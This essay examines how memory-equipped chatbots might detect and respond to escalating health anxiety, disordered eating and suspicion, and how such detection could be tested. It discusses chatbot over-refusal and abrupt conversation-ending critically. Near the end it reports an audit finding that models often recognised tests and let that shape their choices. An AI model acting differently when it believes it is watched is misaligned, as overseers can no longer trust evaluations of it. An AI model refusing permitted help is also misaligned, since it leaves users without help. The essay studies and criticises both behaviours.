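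This sequence is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested as a whole. The questions about daily life have some support from clinical practice. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous describes an imaginary patient with anxiety and OCD who has left a helpful support group and spends several hours a night talking to a chatbot. When his team asked more than 100 clinicians how they would respond, most were curious, but many didn't ask how much the man used the chatbot or when. Torous and a group of colleagues now suggest asking both questions, along with what subjects he returns to, how he feels afterward and what the chatbot has replaced.

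An assistant with memory already has some of these answers. Its memory shows when Dana writes and which subjects she returns to, but not how she feels after she closes the app. The assistant should ask about what's missing, preferably one question at a time. Asking can also bring out important facts the user hasn't mentioned. The man with panic disorder, for example, admitted to his 30 blood pressure readings only after ChatGPT challenged his rechecking.

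When the assistant describes a pattern, it should stick to what the person has written. For example, it could tell a user named Dana, "You've asked whether this could be cancer 14 times." Dana can check that, and she may know that half the questions were for her mother. The assistant shouldn't tell her "You have health anxiety," because that is a diagnosis she can't check and it isn't qualified to make. If she corrects the assistant, the company's software should also correct the stored record, or the assistant will repeat the mistake in later conversations.

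Dana might also say that nothing is wrong. Some people who are becoming ill lose the ability to recognize it, but most people who deny having a problem are right, and if the assistant counted every denial as a symptom, no denial could correct a mistaken concern. The assistant should accept her answer and drop the subject unless she later reports something new.

When the assistant suggests seeing someone, it should say whom to see and why. In the study of 187,093 sessions, ChatGPT suggested professional help at nearly the same rate to people with and without symptoms of depression. People have little reason to act on such a common suggestion. Dana would get more from hearing that her family doctor can help with both her stomach and her worry.

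### Food, symptoms and suspicion

If Gwen asks for three dinners made from rice, zucchini, eggs and olive oil, the assistant should suggest three. It should leave out calorie counts, portion weights and anything that sounds like a new rule, because someone with disordered eating can turn a number into a limit. It could mention that white beans or feta would go well with one of the dishes, and ask whether she misses any of the foods she used to eat.

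Refusing to suggest dinners would be a poor alternative because it gives Gwen no help with eating more, even though the clinician who rated replies for Pucci and colleagues judged every full refusal safe. Banning numbers for everyone would also do harm, since many people with type 1 diabetes count carbohydrates to work out their insulin doses. The assistant needs to know why a user wants a number, which it can find out by asking.

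Ines wants to fast for two days to clear the "toxins" from a slice of birthday cake. The assistant should tell her that cake leaves nothing in the body that a fast would remove, and it shouldn't help her plan the fast. But a correction alone may not address the guilt behind her question. In *What Are the Dangers Around AI and Body Image?* (Hastings, 2025), the therapist Emily Hemendinger advises relatives to respond to a person's feelings rather than to the content of the worry. The assistant could say that it sounds as if the party has left her feeling awful, and ask what happened afterward. Because she is always cold, it should also suggest a medical check-up. If she faints or can't keep fluids down, she needs urgent care.

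Most importantly, the assistant should give someone with health anxiety the same medical advice about a new dangerous symptom that it would give anyone else. If a user's mole starts to bleed, the assistant should tell them to see a doctor promptly, however often they have asked about the mole before. A company could enforce this by having the model work out its medical advice without seeing any note about anxiety, then add any remark about the repeated questions afterward. The model would still need the user's medical history because a swollen calf, for example, is more worrying in someone having chemotherapy.

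Anxious people notice new sensations constantly, so they could use this rule to get fresh reassurance every night. Colin's dermatologist could reduce the problem by telling him in advance which changes mean he should come back. The assistant could then check each new worry against her list instead of starting the discussion again, while still treating a serious symptom as serious even if it isn't on the list.

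The assistant should respond differently to suspicion because it usually can't know whether the suspicion is justified. If Walter asks which poisons have no smell, a list would feed his fear and might also help someone who wanted to poison another person. The assistant also has no basis for telling him that his sister would never hurt him, and if it did, he might conclude that it was on her side. It can say that it doesn't know what is in the soup, that being afraid of food at home must be exhausting, and that some medicines leave a metallic taste. Then it can ask what he has eaten today and whether he feels safe.

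OpenAI (2025) recommended a similar manner for users who seemed vulnerable to extremist recruitment. In an earlier version of its rules for model behavior, it told the assistant to de-escalate without moralizing or lecturing. It also let the assistant call extremist ideas discredited. The assistant can do so because those ideas are public claims it knows about, but it doesn't have comparable knowledge of Walter's kitchen.

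Morrin and colleagues propose that researchers measure how certain people are after talking to a chatbot, and whether they will still consider evidence against their belief. Both signs could also help the assistant decide how worried to be about Walter. The assistant could ask him what else might explain the taste. If he can think of something, discussing it may still help. If he says the question proves that the chatbot is involved, more argument is unlikely to help, and the assistant should focus on getting him to see someone who can examine him.

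A person who suddenly becomes suspicious of others needs a medical assessment, on the same day if they are also confused, feverish or hallucinating. Infections, drugs and lack of sleep can all cause sudden suspicion. An assistant that sent the man with bromide poisoning only to a therapist would have missed the cause.

The questions that suit Walter also suit Joanne, whose partner really is abusing her. If the assistant asks whether she feels safe, she can mention the bruise and the tracking app, and the assistant can tell her about domestic violence services and how to contact them from a phone her partner doesn't control. "Is there someone you trust?" is also safer to ask than "Could you talk to your partner about this?"

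### Whether to withhold reassurance

If relief keeps Colin asking, perhaps the chatbot should stop providing it. Therapists do something like this in exposure and response prevention, a treatment for OCD. The patient deliberately faces something frightening and then resists the usual compulsion. Colin might look at his mole for a minute and then not ask anyone about it.

Exposure and response prevention works well for many people. In a 2005 trial of 122 adults with OCD, Edna Foa and colleagues compared it with the drug clomipramine, the two combined, and a placebo. Sixty-two percent of those who started exposure and response prevention responded, compared with 42 percent on clomipramine alone and 8 percent on the placebo.

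In a trial published in The Lancet in 2014, Peter Tyrer and colleagues tested cognitive behavioral therapy, which also discourages reassurance seeking, in 444 patients with health anxiety. They found these patients by screening people at hospital clinics. After a year, 13.9 percent of the therapy group had reached normal levels of health anxiety, compared with 7.3 percent of those who received standard care. This trial is more relevant to a chatbot than most because its patients had not come to the clinics for therapy. It suggests that treatment can help people found by screening, although most of them remained anxious.

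Both trials tested a course of treatment by trained therapists. Refusing to reassure the patient is only one part of that treatment, so neither trial shows what happens when someone does only that with a frightened person. A therapist also explains why reassurance keeps the fear going, and the patient agrees to try going without it. They decide together what to face first. The therapist knows which medical tests the patient has had and can change the plan the next week if it isn't working.

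A chatbot acting alone offers none of this. Colin hasn't agreed to anything, so he may take its silence about his mole to mean that the truth is too bad to tell him. He can also ask another company's chatbot the same question within a minute, and then the refusal has prevented nothing. Worse, he may have a symptom that no doctor has examined.

The assistant can avoid reinforcing the cycle of worry and reassurance. It should answer a question fully the first time, when the user can't yet be seeking repeated reassurance about it. If the user asks again without new facts, the assistant can say that its earlier answer still stands and turn to how they are feeling. It should not make the answer more emphatic each time, because going from "almost certainly harmless" to "definitely harmless" teaches the user that asking again gets a more reassuring answer.

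Telling Colin "my answer still stands" is itself reassurance. It probably provides less relief than a fresh explanation, but no trial has compared the two. The assistant can justify saying it because it's honest and still lets Colin report something new.

If Colin is already in therapy, he and his therapist could write an instruction for the chatbot, such as "When I ask about the mole, remind me of my plan." The chatbot would then be supporting a treatment he had chosen. New symptoms would still be exempt from the instruction.

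### Advice that comes too early, or not at all

*Remembering Is Not Enough*, which appeared in November 2026, is the most detailed study of how an assistant with memory can give good advice at the wrong moment. Min and colleagues started with chatbot histories donated by 22 people. Each history covered at least six months, and the median was 364 sessions. Software reduced each history to facts about the person's life. The researchers then turned the 22 histories into 1,584 simulated users by varying their writing style and knowledge of health.

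Each simulated user went through 60 sessions with an assistant that kept dated notes. After session 30, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In one version the user never mentioned the crisis again, in another the user returned to it one to three times, and a control version had no crisis. Three crises and three versions for each of the 1,584 users made 14,256 simulations.

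Three clinicians helped the researchers define four stages of recovery, from immediate danger to rebuilding a normal routine. Advice was premature if it suited a later stage than the user had reached, unless the user had asked for it or safety required it. Telling someone still shaking from a panic attack to start therapy would usually be premature. Advice lagged behind the user's stage if it offered only calming techniques to someone ready to plan.

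When simulated users never returned to the crisis, 20.8 percent of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 14.9 percent when they did. The researchers also found that 7.4 percent of advice was premature in the turns after a crisis session or a later return to it, compared with 2.3 percent in calm stretches of the same conversations, so the problem was partly specific to crises.

Users who had stalled received premature advice most often, at 18.4 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for those who were clearly recovering. Dana is stalled almost by definition, so when she asks the same question for the fifteenth time, an assistant may press her to make a bigger change than she is ready for.

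The assistant rarely did anything the clinicians considered unproductive, which happened in only 1.8 percent of sessions. Far more often, it left out support they expected:

| Crisis | Sessions missing support when the user didn't return to the crisis | When the user did return to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 82.7% | 66.8% |
| Self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 59.3% | 30.8% |

The most common omissions were failing to follow up and failing to help plan the next steps. In anxiety runs without a return to the crisis, 41.6 percent of the advice given to users who were ready to move on was suited to an earlier stage. An assistant could push Dana toward therapy too soon and then treat her as fragile after she had recovered.

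The scoring may explain some of the premature advice. A simulated user moved to the next stage only after two messages that showed progress, and a user who dropped the subject might never send those messages. The scoring would then keep her at an early stage even while she happily discussed her job, and could mark sensible long-term advice as premature. This might help explain why the rate of premature advice fell when users talked about the crisis again.

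The study also tested only one assistant model, Gemma 4 31B. In a side test with one simulated person, ChatGPT 5.4-mini made 56 recommendations over 30 sessions and Gemma made 13, so other assistants may time their advice very differently. Language models played the users and judged most of the results. Human annotators checked a sample of the advice labels and agreed with them about 71 percent of the time. None of the crises involved orthorexia, paranoia or repeated questions about one disease. The study also could not measure whether any real person got better.

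Its most useful lesson for these three patterns is probably that the assistant should follow up only when the user returns to the subject. If Dana says she will ask her doctor about the worry, the assistant should ask how it went the next time she brings up her stomach, but not when she wants help with an email. Min and colleagues warn that unprompted check-ins might be unwelcome reminders, and they reject the conclusion that assistants should intervene more by default.

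### The objection that this is paternalistic

An adult who asks a chatbot for a recipe may resent a comment on her eating habits. A friend can make that comment because the friendship gives him some standing and he has seen how she eats. The chatbot lacks both that standing and that knowledge, and the company behind it has a commercial interest in how she uses it.

The objection is strongest against steps that take a choice away. If the assistant refuses Gwen's request for dinners, or alerts her sister without permission, it overrides her for her own good. She can ignore a question that the assistant asks while giving her the dinners. Keeping quiet isn't neutral when she has asked the company to tell her about a pattern and its software has found one.

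Hidden changes, such as leaving out calorie counts without saying so, are harder to defend because the assistant is making a decision for Gwen that she doesn't know about. Leaving the counts out of a recipe is minor because she didn't ask for them. If she does ask, the assistant should either provide them or explain why it would rather not, for example because she has said that counting makes her ill.

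Anthropic and OpenAI both try to balance users' wellbeing against their autonomy in the documents they publish on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest" and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. In one example, a user says his boss will fire him if he can't fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and use its judgment about whether to address it.

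Askell and colleagues warn against training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. They worry that a model that followed this rule even when it didn't help would learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. That fits the graded response, in which a referral needs a reason. They also reject the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, which counts against refusing to give Gwen her recipes.

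OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's Model Spec on October 29, 2026, organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to their circumstances. A new subsection covers how the model should use memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

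Telling Dana about her pattern could serve both agency and care, since she would understand her behavior better and could decide what to do about it. But permission to use a memory of her preferences doesn't obviously cover a conclusion about what is wrong with her. General values also give little help when they conflict. In his commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example based on Gwen's dinners would be more useful.

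### Ending a conversation

Some chatbots stop abruptly when a dangerous subject comes up. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a psychotherapist walking out of the room when the conversation gets tricky. They cite research in which people whose therapy ended prematurely did worse, and evidence from crisis lines that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt someone who is calming down.

This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge. People who leave therapy early may already have been doing worse, and a chatbot is not a therapist. But the evidence is enough to reject the assumption that stopping is harmless. The risk seems especially high for Walter, who might take a sudden refusal as proof that someone had interfered with the chatbot.

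The assistant shouldn't keep answering indefinitely, since Colin could spend the whole night asking about his mole. It can decline one request and keep talking. It might say that it won't go through the photographs again tonight, but that he can still tell it about any new change and they could talk about how to get some sleep. If it has to stop altogether, it should explain why and tell him where else he can get help.

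### Trusted contacts

In May 2026, OpenAI launched a feature that lets an adult name one other adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that if automated monitoring then finds signs of a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff may review the conversation. If they agree that the situation may be serious, the contact gets a short message, without chat details, saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. OpenAI aims to complete its reviews in under an hour, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults*.

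The design avoids several problems with alerts. The user chooses the contact in advance and learns about a possible alert before anyone reads the conversation, and the contact learns only the general reason for the alert. A human check should also reduce false alarms, though OpenAI warns that a notification may not reflect what the person is experiencing.

People have to find the feature before it can help them. When a reporter looked into it for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), she and her editor had never seen a prompt to set it up, and neither had a colleague who opened a new account. When asked about it directly, ChatGPT at first suggested that they were thinking of another app. The feature didn't work in voice chats, and OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving a number.

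Experts who spoke to NPR saw some value in it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist, said people in her organization's focus groups had wanted a way to name someone while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted it would reach people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because they often believe they are a burden to others.

The feature covers only suicide, so it wouldn't help Gwen, Colin or Walter unless one of them became suicidal. Extending it to their problems would be a mistake for now. The immediate danger of suicide can justify risking a false alarm, but someone's diet is rarely so urgent. ChatGPT also offers conversation starters to people it encourages to reach out, and the assistant could easily do the same for people with health obsessions. For example, it could help Dana write to her sister about how frightened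 she has been, and let her decide whether to send it.

### Two replies to Dana

In week three, Dana's doctor examined her, found nothing alarming and prescribed a month of tablets to reduce stomach acid, with another appointment if they didn't work. It is now three in the morning in week five. Dana asks the chatbot whether doctors ever miss stomach tumors. She mentions that she has been awake since one and that she missed choir again. A poor reply might read:

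> I understand, but you definitely don't have stomach cancer. You have asked about this 14 times, which shows that you have health anxiety. I won't answer any more questions about your stomach. I encourage you to contact a mental health professional.

A better one might read:

> Yes, they sometimes do, which is one reason your doctor wants to see you again if the tablets don't help. Reasons to call sooner are food sticking when you swallow, repeated vomiting, or losing weight without trying. Vomiting blood or passing black stools needs emergency care. Has any of that happened? If not, what I told you on Tuesday hasn't changed. You've asked about this 14 times in five weeks, and the answers don't seem to help for long, though I may be wrong about that. You said you're missing sleep and choir. How much of your day does this take up? If it's a lot, your doctor can help with the worry as well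 as your stomach.

In the poor reply, the chatbot doesn't answer the question and claims a certainty that no chatbot could have. Dana will probably soon find an article about a missed tumor and trust the chatbot less. In the better reply, the chatbot admits that doctors make mistakes and explains what Dana's doctor has done to guard against them.

Both replies mention the 14 questions, but in the poor one the assistant uses them as proof that she has a disorder. In the better one, it presents them as an observation she can dispute and connects them to two losses she has described. It also asks how much of her day the worry takes, because it can't tell that from her messages.

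The most dangerous part of the poor reply is the refusal to discuss Dana's stomach again. If her stools turned black the next day, she might not mention it. The poor reply also leaves her alone at three in the morning with a diagnosis and a vague instruction to find a professional, while the better reply directs her to a doctor she already knows.

The better reply also has a drawback, since its list of symptoms may lead Dana to start weighing herself every morning to check for one of them. The assistant should still include the list the first time, because she needs to know when to get help. If she asks again the next day with nothing new to report, it can refer to the list without repeating it.

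## How to test detection and response

A company would need to test whether its chatbot notices the escalating pattern, whether it responds well and at the right time, and whether the person is better off afterward. The better of the two replies to Dana, who feared she had stomach cancer, looks sensible, but it might not help her.

Detecting the pattern, responding well and helping the user are separate results, and success at one doesn't establish success at the others. Software could count Dana's 14 questions correctly and then respond badly by telling her that she has health anxiety. It could send the better reply, and she could still spend the rest of the night weighing herself. If Dana sleeps well in week eight, her stomach tablets may be the reason. A kind reply at three in the morning doesn't prove that the chatbot detected anything, since it might write the same thing to anyone.

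Most published tests concern the quality of the reply, usually within one conversation.

### Ten turns with a simulated patient

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an automated test of how chatbots treat people with mental health problems. Each conversation involves three language models: the chatbot being tested, a simulated user instructed to play a person with a given history and aim, and a judge that scores the chatbot's replies against written criteria.

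The researchers created 30 user profiles by pairing each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with each of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting reassurance, or getting help with a risky plan. They ran each profile three times against each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, producing 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns (one user message and one reply per turn), with a median of eight. The judge rated how concerning the chatbot's behavior was from 1 to 10 and also scored it for specific faults, such as reinforcing false beliefs.

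Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Of the six aims, reassurance produced the least concerning behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. Companies have since replaced all nine models.

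Concerning behavior also increased as conversations went on, most steeply in mania and psychosis. The study's design may explain some of this increase, because the researchers told the simulated user to plan messages likely to provoke a safety failure. But they also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores averaged about 0.4 points lower than in the original. The difference is small, but it suggests that a chatbot's own bad reply makes the following ones worse.

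To check the judge, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges, and more than one doctor rated some of them. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the judge's was 0.49, compared with only 0.41 between two doctors. The judge therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but this is less impressive because the doctors agreed so little. Only ten of the 27 reported a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist among the paper's authors also rated whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did. The doctors gave 80 percent of the simulated users' messages one of the top two ratings for realism.

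The low scores for OCD are the result most relevant to Colin, who has asked about the same mole 40 times, but they aren't much reason to worry less. If reassurance does its harm through months of repetition, ten turns are too few to show much of it. When the judge scored individual turns, it read each exchange without the earlier ones, so it would have given the fortieth answer to Colin the same score as the first. Scores were also higher than the OCD average when the simulated user tried to become dependent on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky.

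SIM-VAIL can't show whether a chatbot would detect a change across sessions, because every conversation started with no history. The researchers used developer interfaces, without the memory that a consumer product may have. They also scored only what each chatbot wrote, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same bland, careful reply could score well without recognizing anyone's problem. None of the profiles included an eating disorder or health anxiety. Weilnhammer and colleagues also state that they did not design the test to predict risk for individual users.

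### Scoring the whole path

Many other tests grade a single reply, often the last one. Morrin and colleagues argue that tests should score the trajectory, or how the replies change over the whole conversation. Suppose one chatbot tells Walter from the start that it can't know what is in his soup. Another agrees for eight turns that his sister may be poisoning him, then recommends a doctor. A test that graded only the last reply might score them equally. SIM-VAIL found a group of conversations in which concerning behavior rose and then fell, and a last-reply test would have passed many of them.

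Morrin and colleagues propose reporting when the first warning sign appears, whether the chatbot corrects itself after a challenge, and how long its safety advice lasts. They suggest using time-to-event methods, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go before a relapse. If one version of a chatbot typically confirms a delusion by turn 4 and another by turn 11, the second gives the user more time to stop or be interrupted, even though both fail.

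Longer tests can reveal failures that shorter ones miss. Morrin and colleagues describe a 40-turn OpenAI test of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more stable. A five-turn test might have shown little difference between them.

Even 40 turns is short compared with the harmful conversations clinicians hear about, which often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin and colleagues recommend checking short tests against occasional long ones. Counting turns doesn't suit Gwen's case, however, because her 17 questions about food could be 17 one-turn conversations. A trajectory score would not detect the pattern unless it covered multiple sessions.

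A trajectory score still describes only text, which Morrin and colleagues consider an unreliable guide to a person's mental state. They want researchers to measure people's certainty after a conversation, ask how strongly people want to continue, and find out how they slept that night.

### What the developers report

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic evaluated disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm. Three weeks later, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic described the model's mental health results as comparable to those of its predecessor, Opus 5, and reported that Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests.

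That is mildly encouraging, but a "comparable" result is only as good as the predecessor's, and a summary of all mental health results could hide a change in the replies about food. The over-refusal finding covers many sensitive subjects, so it doesn't show how often the model would refuse Paul, who has celiac disease and needs long, exact lists of what he can't eat.

Some of the most useful findings have been qualitative, such as the unneeded personal numbers that experts noticed in Sonnet 5's replies. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that replies in some harm-reduction conversations were longer and more detailed than they should be. Observations like these can reveal faults that no one thought to score. To learn whether a fault is getting rarer, the company would have to count it the same way for each model.

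Anthropic has published such counts for multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm. It judged that Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56 percent of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent and Opus 4.5 in 86 percent. These overall scores don't show where in a conversation the failures occurred.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests of mental health conversations and emotional reliance. After working with more than 170 experts, OpenAI reported 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of its desired behavior. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to publish a separate score for disordered eating, so neither can be compared with other companies on it.

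Independent researchers may do some of the missing testing. In August 2026, Anthropic announced $5 million in grants for outside tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. As an example of the difficulty, it cited ordinary diet advice given to someone with a history of disordered eating.

The accompanying guidance, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, recommends measuring over-refusal as well as harm. This matters a great deal for food, because a chatbot that refused all of Gwen's questions about diet would get a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful tips. The guidance also recommends a separate pass-or-fail score for each quality, cases of differing severity, and graders whose agreement with human experts has been measured. It suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn test and 1,000 for a simple single-turn one.

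SIM-VAIL falls short of this guidance in two ways. It tested chatbots through developer interfaces, which the guidance advises against when measuring risk in a consumer product. It also used Anthropic models to play the users and judge the replies, and an Anthropic model scored best. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for favoritism. When an OpenAI model took over both roles, Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the 3.02 came from the Anthropic judge. In another check, judges were more lenient when exactly the same model had written the reply.

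### eRisk and the cost of a late flag

eRisk, a series of computer science competitions, has tested early detection from people's writing since 2017. Each team's software receives the posts of many Reddit users in the order they were written and has to identify which users have a condition after reading as few posts as possible.

The tests covered anorexia in 2018, 2019 and 2024. In the 2018 test, 41 of the 320 users had written that they had been diagnosed with it. In a related task from 2022 to 2024, software read a person's posts and predicted their answers to a standard eating disorder questionnaire.

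For the detection tasks, eRisk used a score called ERDE, short for early risk detection error, which David Losada and Fabio Crestani had proposed in 2016. Lower is better. Each user adds an error that depends on what the software did:

- a miss costs 1
- a false alarm costs a smaller amount, *c*
- correctly leaving someone alone costs 0
- a correct flag after *k* posts costs L(*k*) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k* − *o*))

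The value *o* sets when the penalty for delay rises sharply. A correct flag receives almost no penalty well before *o*, a penalty of exactly 0.5 at *o*, and almost the same penalty as a miss soon afterward. The competitions set *o* to 5 and 50 posts. In the first competition, the organizers set *c* to the share of users who had the condition, about 0.13.

The same score could apply to chatbot sessions, with *o* set to 10 sessions and *c* to 0.13, for example. The software should flag Gwen and Ines, whose diets keep shrinking, but not Paul, who has celiac disease, or Omar, who has eaten the same healthy food for ten years.

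| User | What the software does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gwen | Flags her after 7 sessions | 0.05 |
| Ines | Flags her after 13 sessions | 0.95 |
| Paul | Flags him by mistake | 0.13 |
| Omar | Leaves him alone | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.28** |

The penalty for flagging Ines six sessions later than Gwen is almost as large as the penalty for missing her altogether. Nothing about eating disorders justifies lowering the score so sharply for a delay, since a good question in session 13 could still help Ines.

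The small penalty for false alarms is a bigger problem. If the software flagged all four people after one session, the two correct flags would each get a penalty near zero and the two false alarms 0.13 each. The average error would fall to 0.065, a much better score, even though the software couldn't tell anyone apart. A company that optimized its software for ERDE with these settings could end up alarming many healthy users. It would do better to report misses, false alarms and delay separately, or to set *c* according to what the assistant does after a flag.

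There are other reasons why success at eRisk may not carry over to chatbots. People who announce a diagnosis on Reddit may write more openly about their illness than Gwen, who doesn't think she is ill. Their posts may also date from years after they became ill, so even a flag after five posts could come very late in the illness. The original depression data is still worth copying in one respect, because its comparison group included some people who wrote about depression for other reasons, such as a relative's illness.

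### A test with months of history

A test of these patterns would need conversation histories that span months, with each worrying history paired with a matched harmless one. Nobody seems to have run such a test. The design below is one way to do it.

Clinicians and people who have had these conditions would write the histories together, starting from real ones donated by users. The 60-session simulations by Min and colleagues show that software can play out histories of this length. In each pair of histories, the two users would ask about the same subjects, equally often and over the same months, among hundreds of sessions about email and homework. They would differ in why they ask and what they do with the answers. Gwen's history might be paired with that of someone who cooks for a housemate with a milk allergy.

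Pairing each worrying history with a harmless one on the same subject helps reveal when a detector reacts only to the subject. If it flags 80 of 100 worrying histories but also 75 of their harmless partners, it has mostly learned to recognize questions about food.

Some pairs should include a change in behavior or symptoms. In one, a user like Lena could narrow her diet for three months and then start eating bread and cheese again, to test whether the system stops treating her as at risk. In others, both people could report the same new danger in the last session, such as a mole that has started to bleed, and both should get the same urgent advice regardless of how the system has assessed their anxiety.

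The testers would then run each history several times, changing only what the assistant can see of the past.

| What the assistant can see | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The last session only | Whether the last message is enough to trigger a flag |
| The product's ordinary memory | What a real user would get |
| Every session, in order | What the model could do with a complete record |

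If the assistant does well with the complete record and badly with ordinary memory, the company should change what it stores. If it does badly with both, better storage won't help. Memory could also make replies worse, for example if an old note about anxiety made the advice about the bleeding mole less urgent. Testers could detect that only by comparing the replies with those given with memory off.

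Anthropic already takes real conversations about mental health struggles, which users have shared through its feedback button, and has a new model continue them from the middle. Testers could use the same technique here by giving a model a history in which Colin has already received 30 reassuring answers, then checking whether it changes course or reassures him again.

### Labels and scores

At least three clinicians should independently read every history, one month at a time, without knowing which member of the pair they have. After each month, they would decide whether the assistant should do nothing, keep watching, ask a question or urge the person to get help. The measured delay starts in the first month when most of them would have the assistant ask a question.

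Clinicians will disagree about which histories are worrying, and testers should report how often. Suppose two clinicians each call half of 100 histories worrying and agree on 75. Random labeling would have produced agreement on about 50, so they achieved 25 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, which statisticians call a kappa of 0.5. A detector that agreed with either clinician on 75 histories would be doing about as well as the other clinician. Testers should report results separately for the histories on which clinicians split, instead of assigning those histories a majority label.

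A model judge could help with the volume of reading, but it needs the option to report no problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that when researchers require Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will produce one, however trivial, so the results overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic recommends adding an explicit "nothing notable" option.

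The test would produce four main scores:

- misses, as a share of the worrying histories
- false alarms, as a share of the harmless ones
- delay, in weeks after the clinicians' starting point
- reply quality, for every history, whether or not the system flagged it

Graders would assess reply quality by scoring separately whether the reply answered the question, gave the right advice about any new symptom, avoided a diagnosis, and left the person room to disagree. With a single combined score, a very polite reply could rate well even if it missed a melanoma.

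The number of worrying histories limits how precisely the test can measure misses. If the detector finds 80 of 100, its true sensitivity for histories like these could plausibly be between 71 and 87 percent. That may be precise enough to choose between two designs, but measuring the false alarm rate requires many more cases.

### Why 100 harmless histories are too few

If the detector's true false-alarm rate is *p* and the 100 harmless histories are independent of one another, the chance that it flags none of them is (1 − *p*)^100. A detector that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless histories would therefore pass the test perfectly about one time in 20, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05.

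If a test produces no false alarms in 100 histories, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 3 percent. A 3 percent rate would wrongly flag 30,000 of a million healthy users. With no false alarms in *n* histories, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 histories. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in that many histories would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent.

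| Harmless histories, none flagged | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Possible false alarms per million healthy users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

One false alarm in 3,000 histories raises the upper limit on the false alarm rate to about 0.16 percent. Bringing it back down to 0.1 percent would take about 4,750 histories with only one false alarm. The same calculation applies separately to each group of users that the company wants to protect. If only 100 of the 3,000 histories come from people with chronic illnesses, the upper limit for that group is 3 percent even with no false alarms.

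Nobody could write 3,000 convincing histories by hand, and generating them as variations on a few originals wouldn't help, because the formula assumes independent cases. Min and colleagues built all their simulated users from 22 people's histories, and a detector that handles one of those people correctly will probably handle most of that person's variants correctly too.

Matched histories are also harder to classify than ordinary ones because their writers design them to look worrying, so a detector might wrongly flag 10 percent of them but very few real users. A sensible test would use perhaps 100 pairs to find out what confuses the detector, and several thousand ordinary donated histories to estimate how often it would be wrong in practice. Clinicians would have to examine only the flagged donated histories closely to count the false alarms. Some flags could be correct, because by Kikas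 and colleagues' estimates, about 60 to 390 of every 3,000 ordinary adults have health anxiety.

### Studies of real people

The model being tested may also recognize that a history is simulated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, evidence from inside the model indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. The audit looked for misbehavior in general rather than poor mental health support. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognized that it was being audited, but they tested older models and could see only what the chatbots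 wrote.

Real conversations avoid this problem, but getting them is difficult. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers query samples of about 250,000 Claude conversations. The researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups, which protects privacy well. But each study drew its own random sample, so no one could follow a person from one month to the next.

Researchers need consent to follow people over time. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts and, where possible, link these to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Those records would show what happened after the conversations ended. Researchers would store names separately from the data and access the data only through secure research systems.

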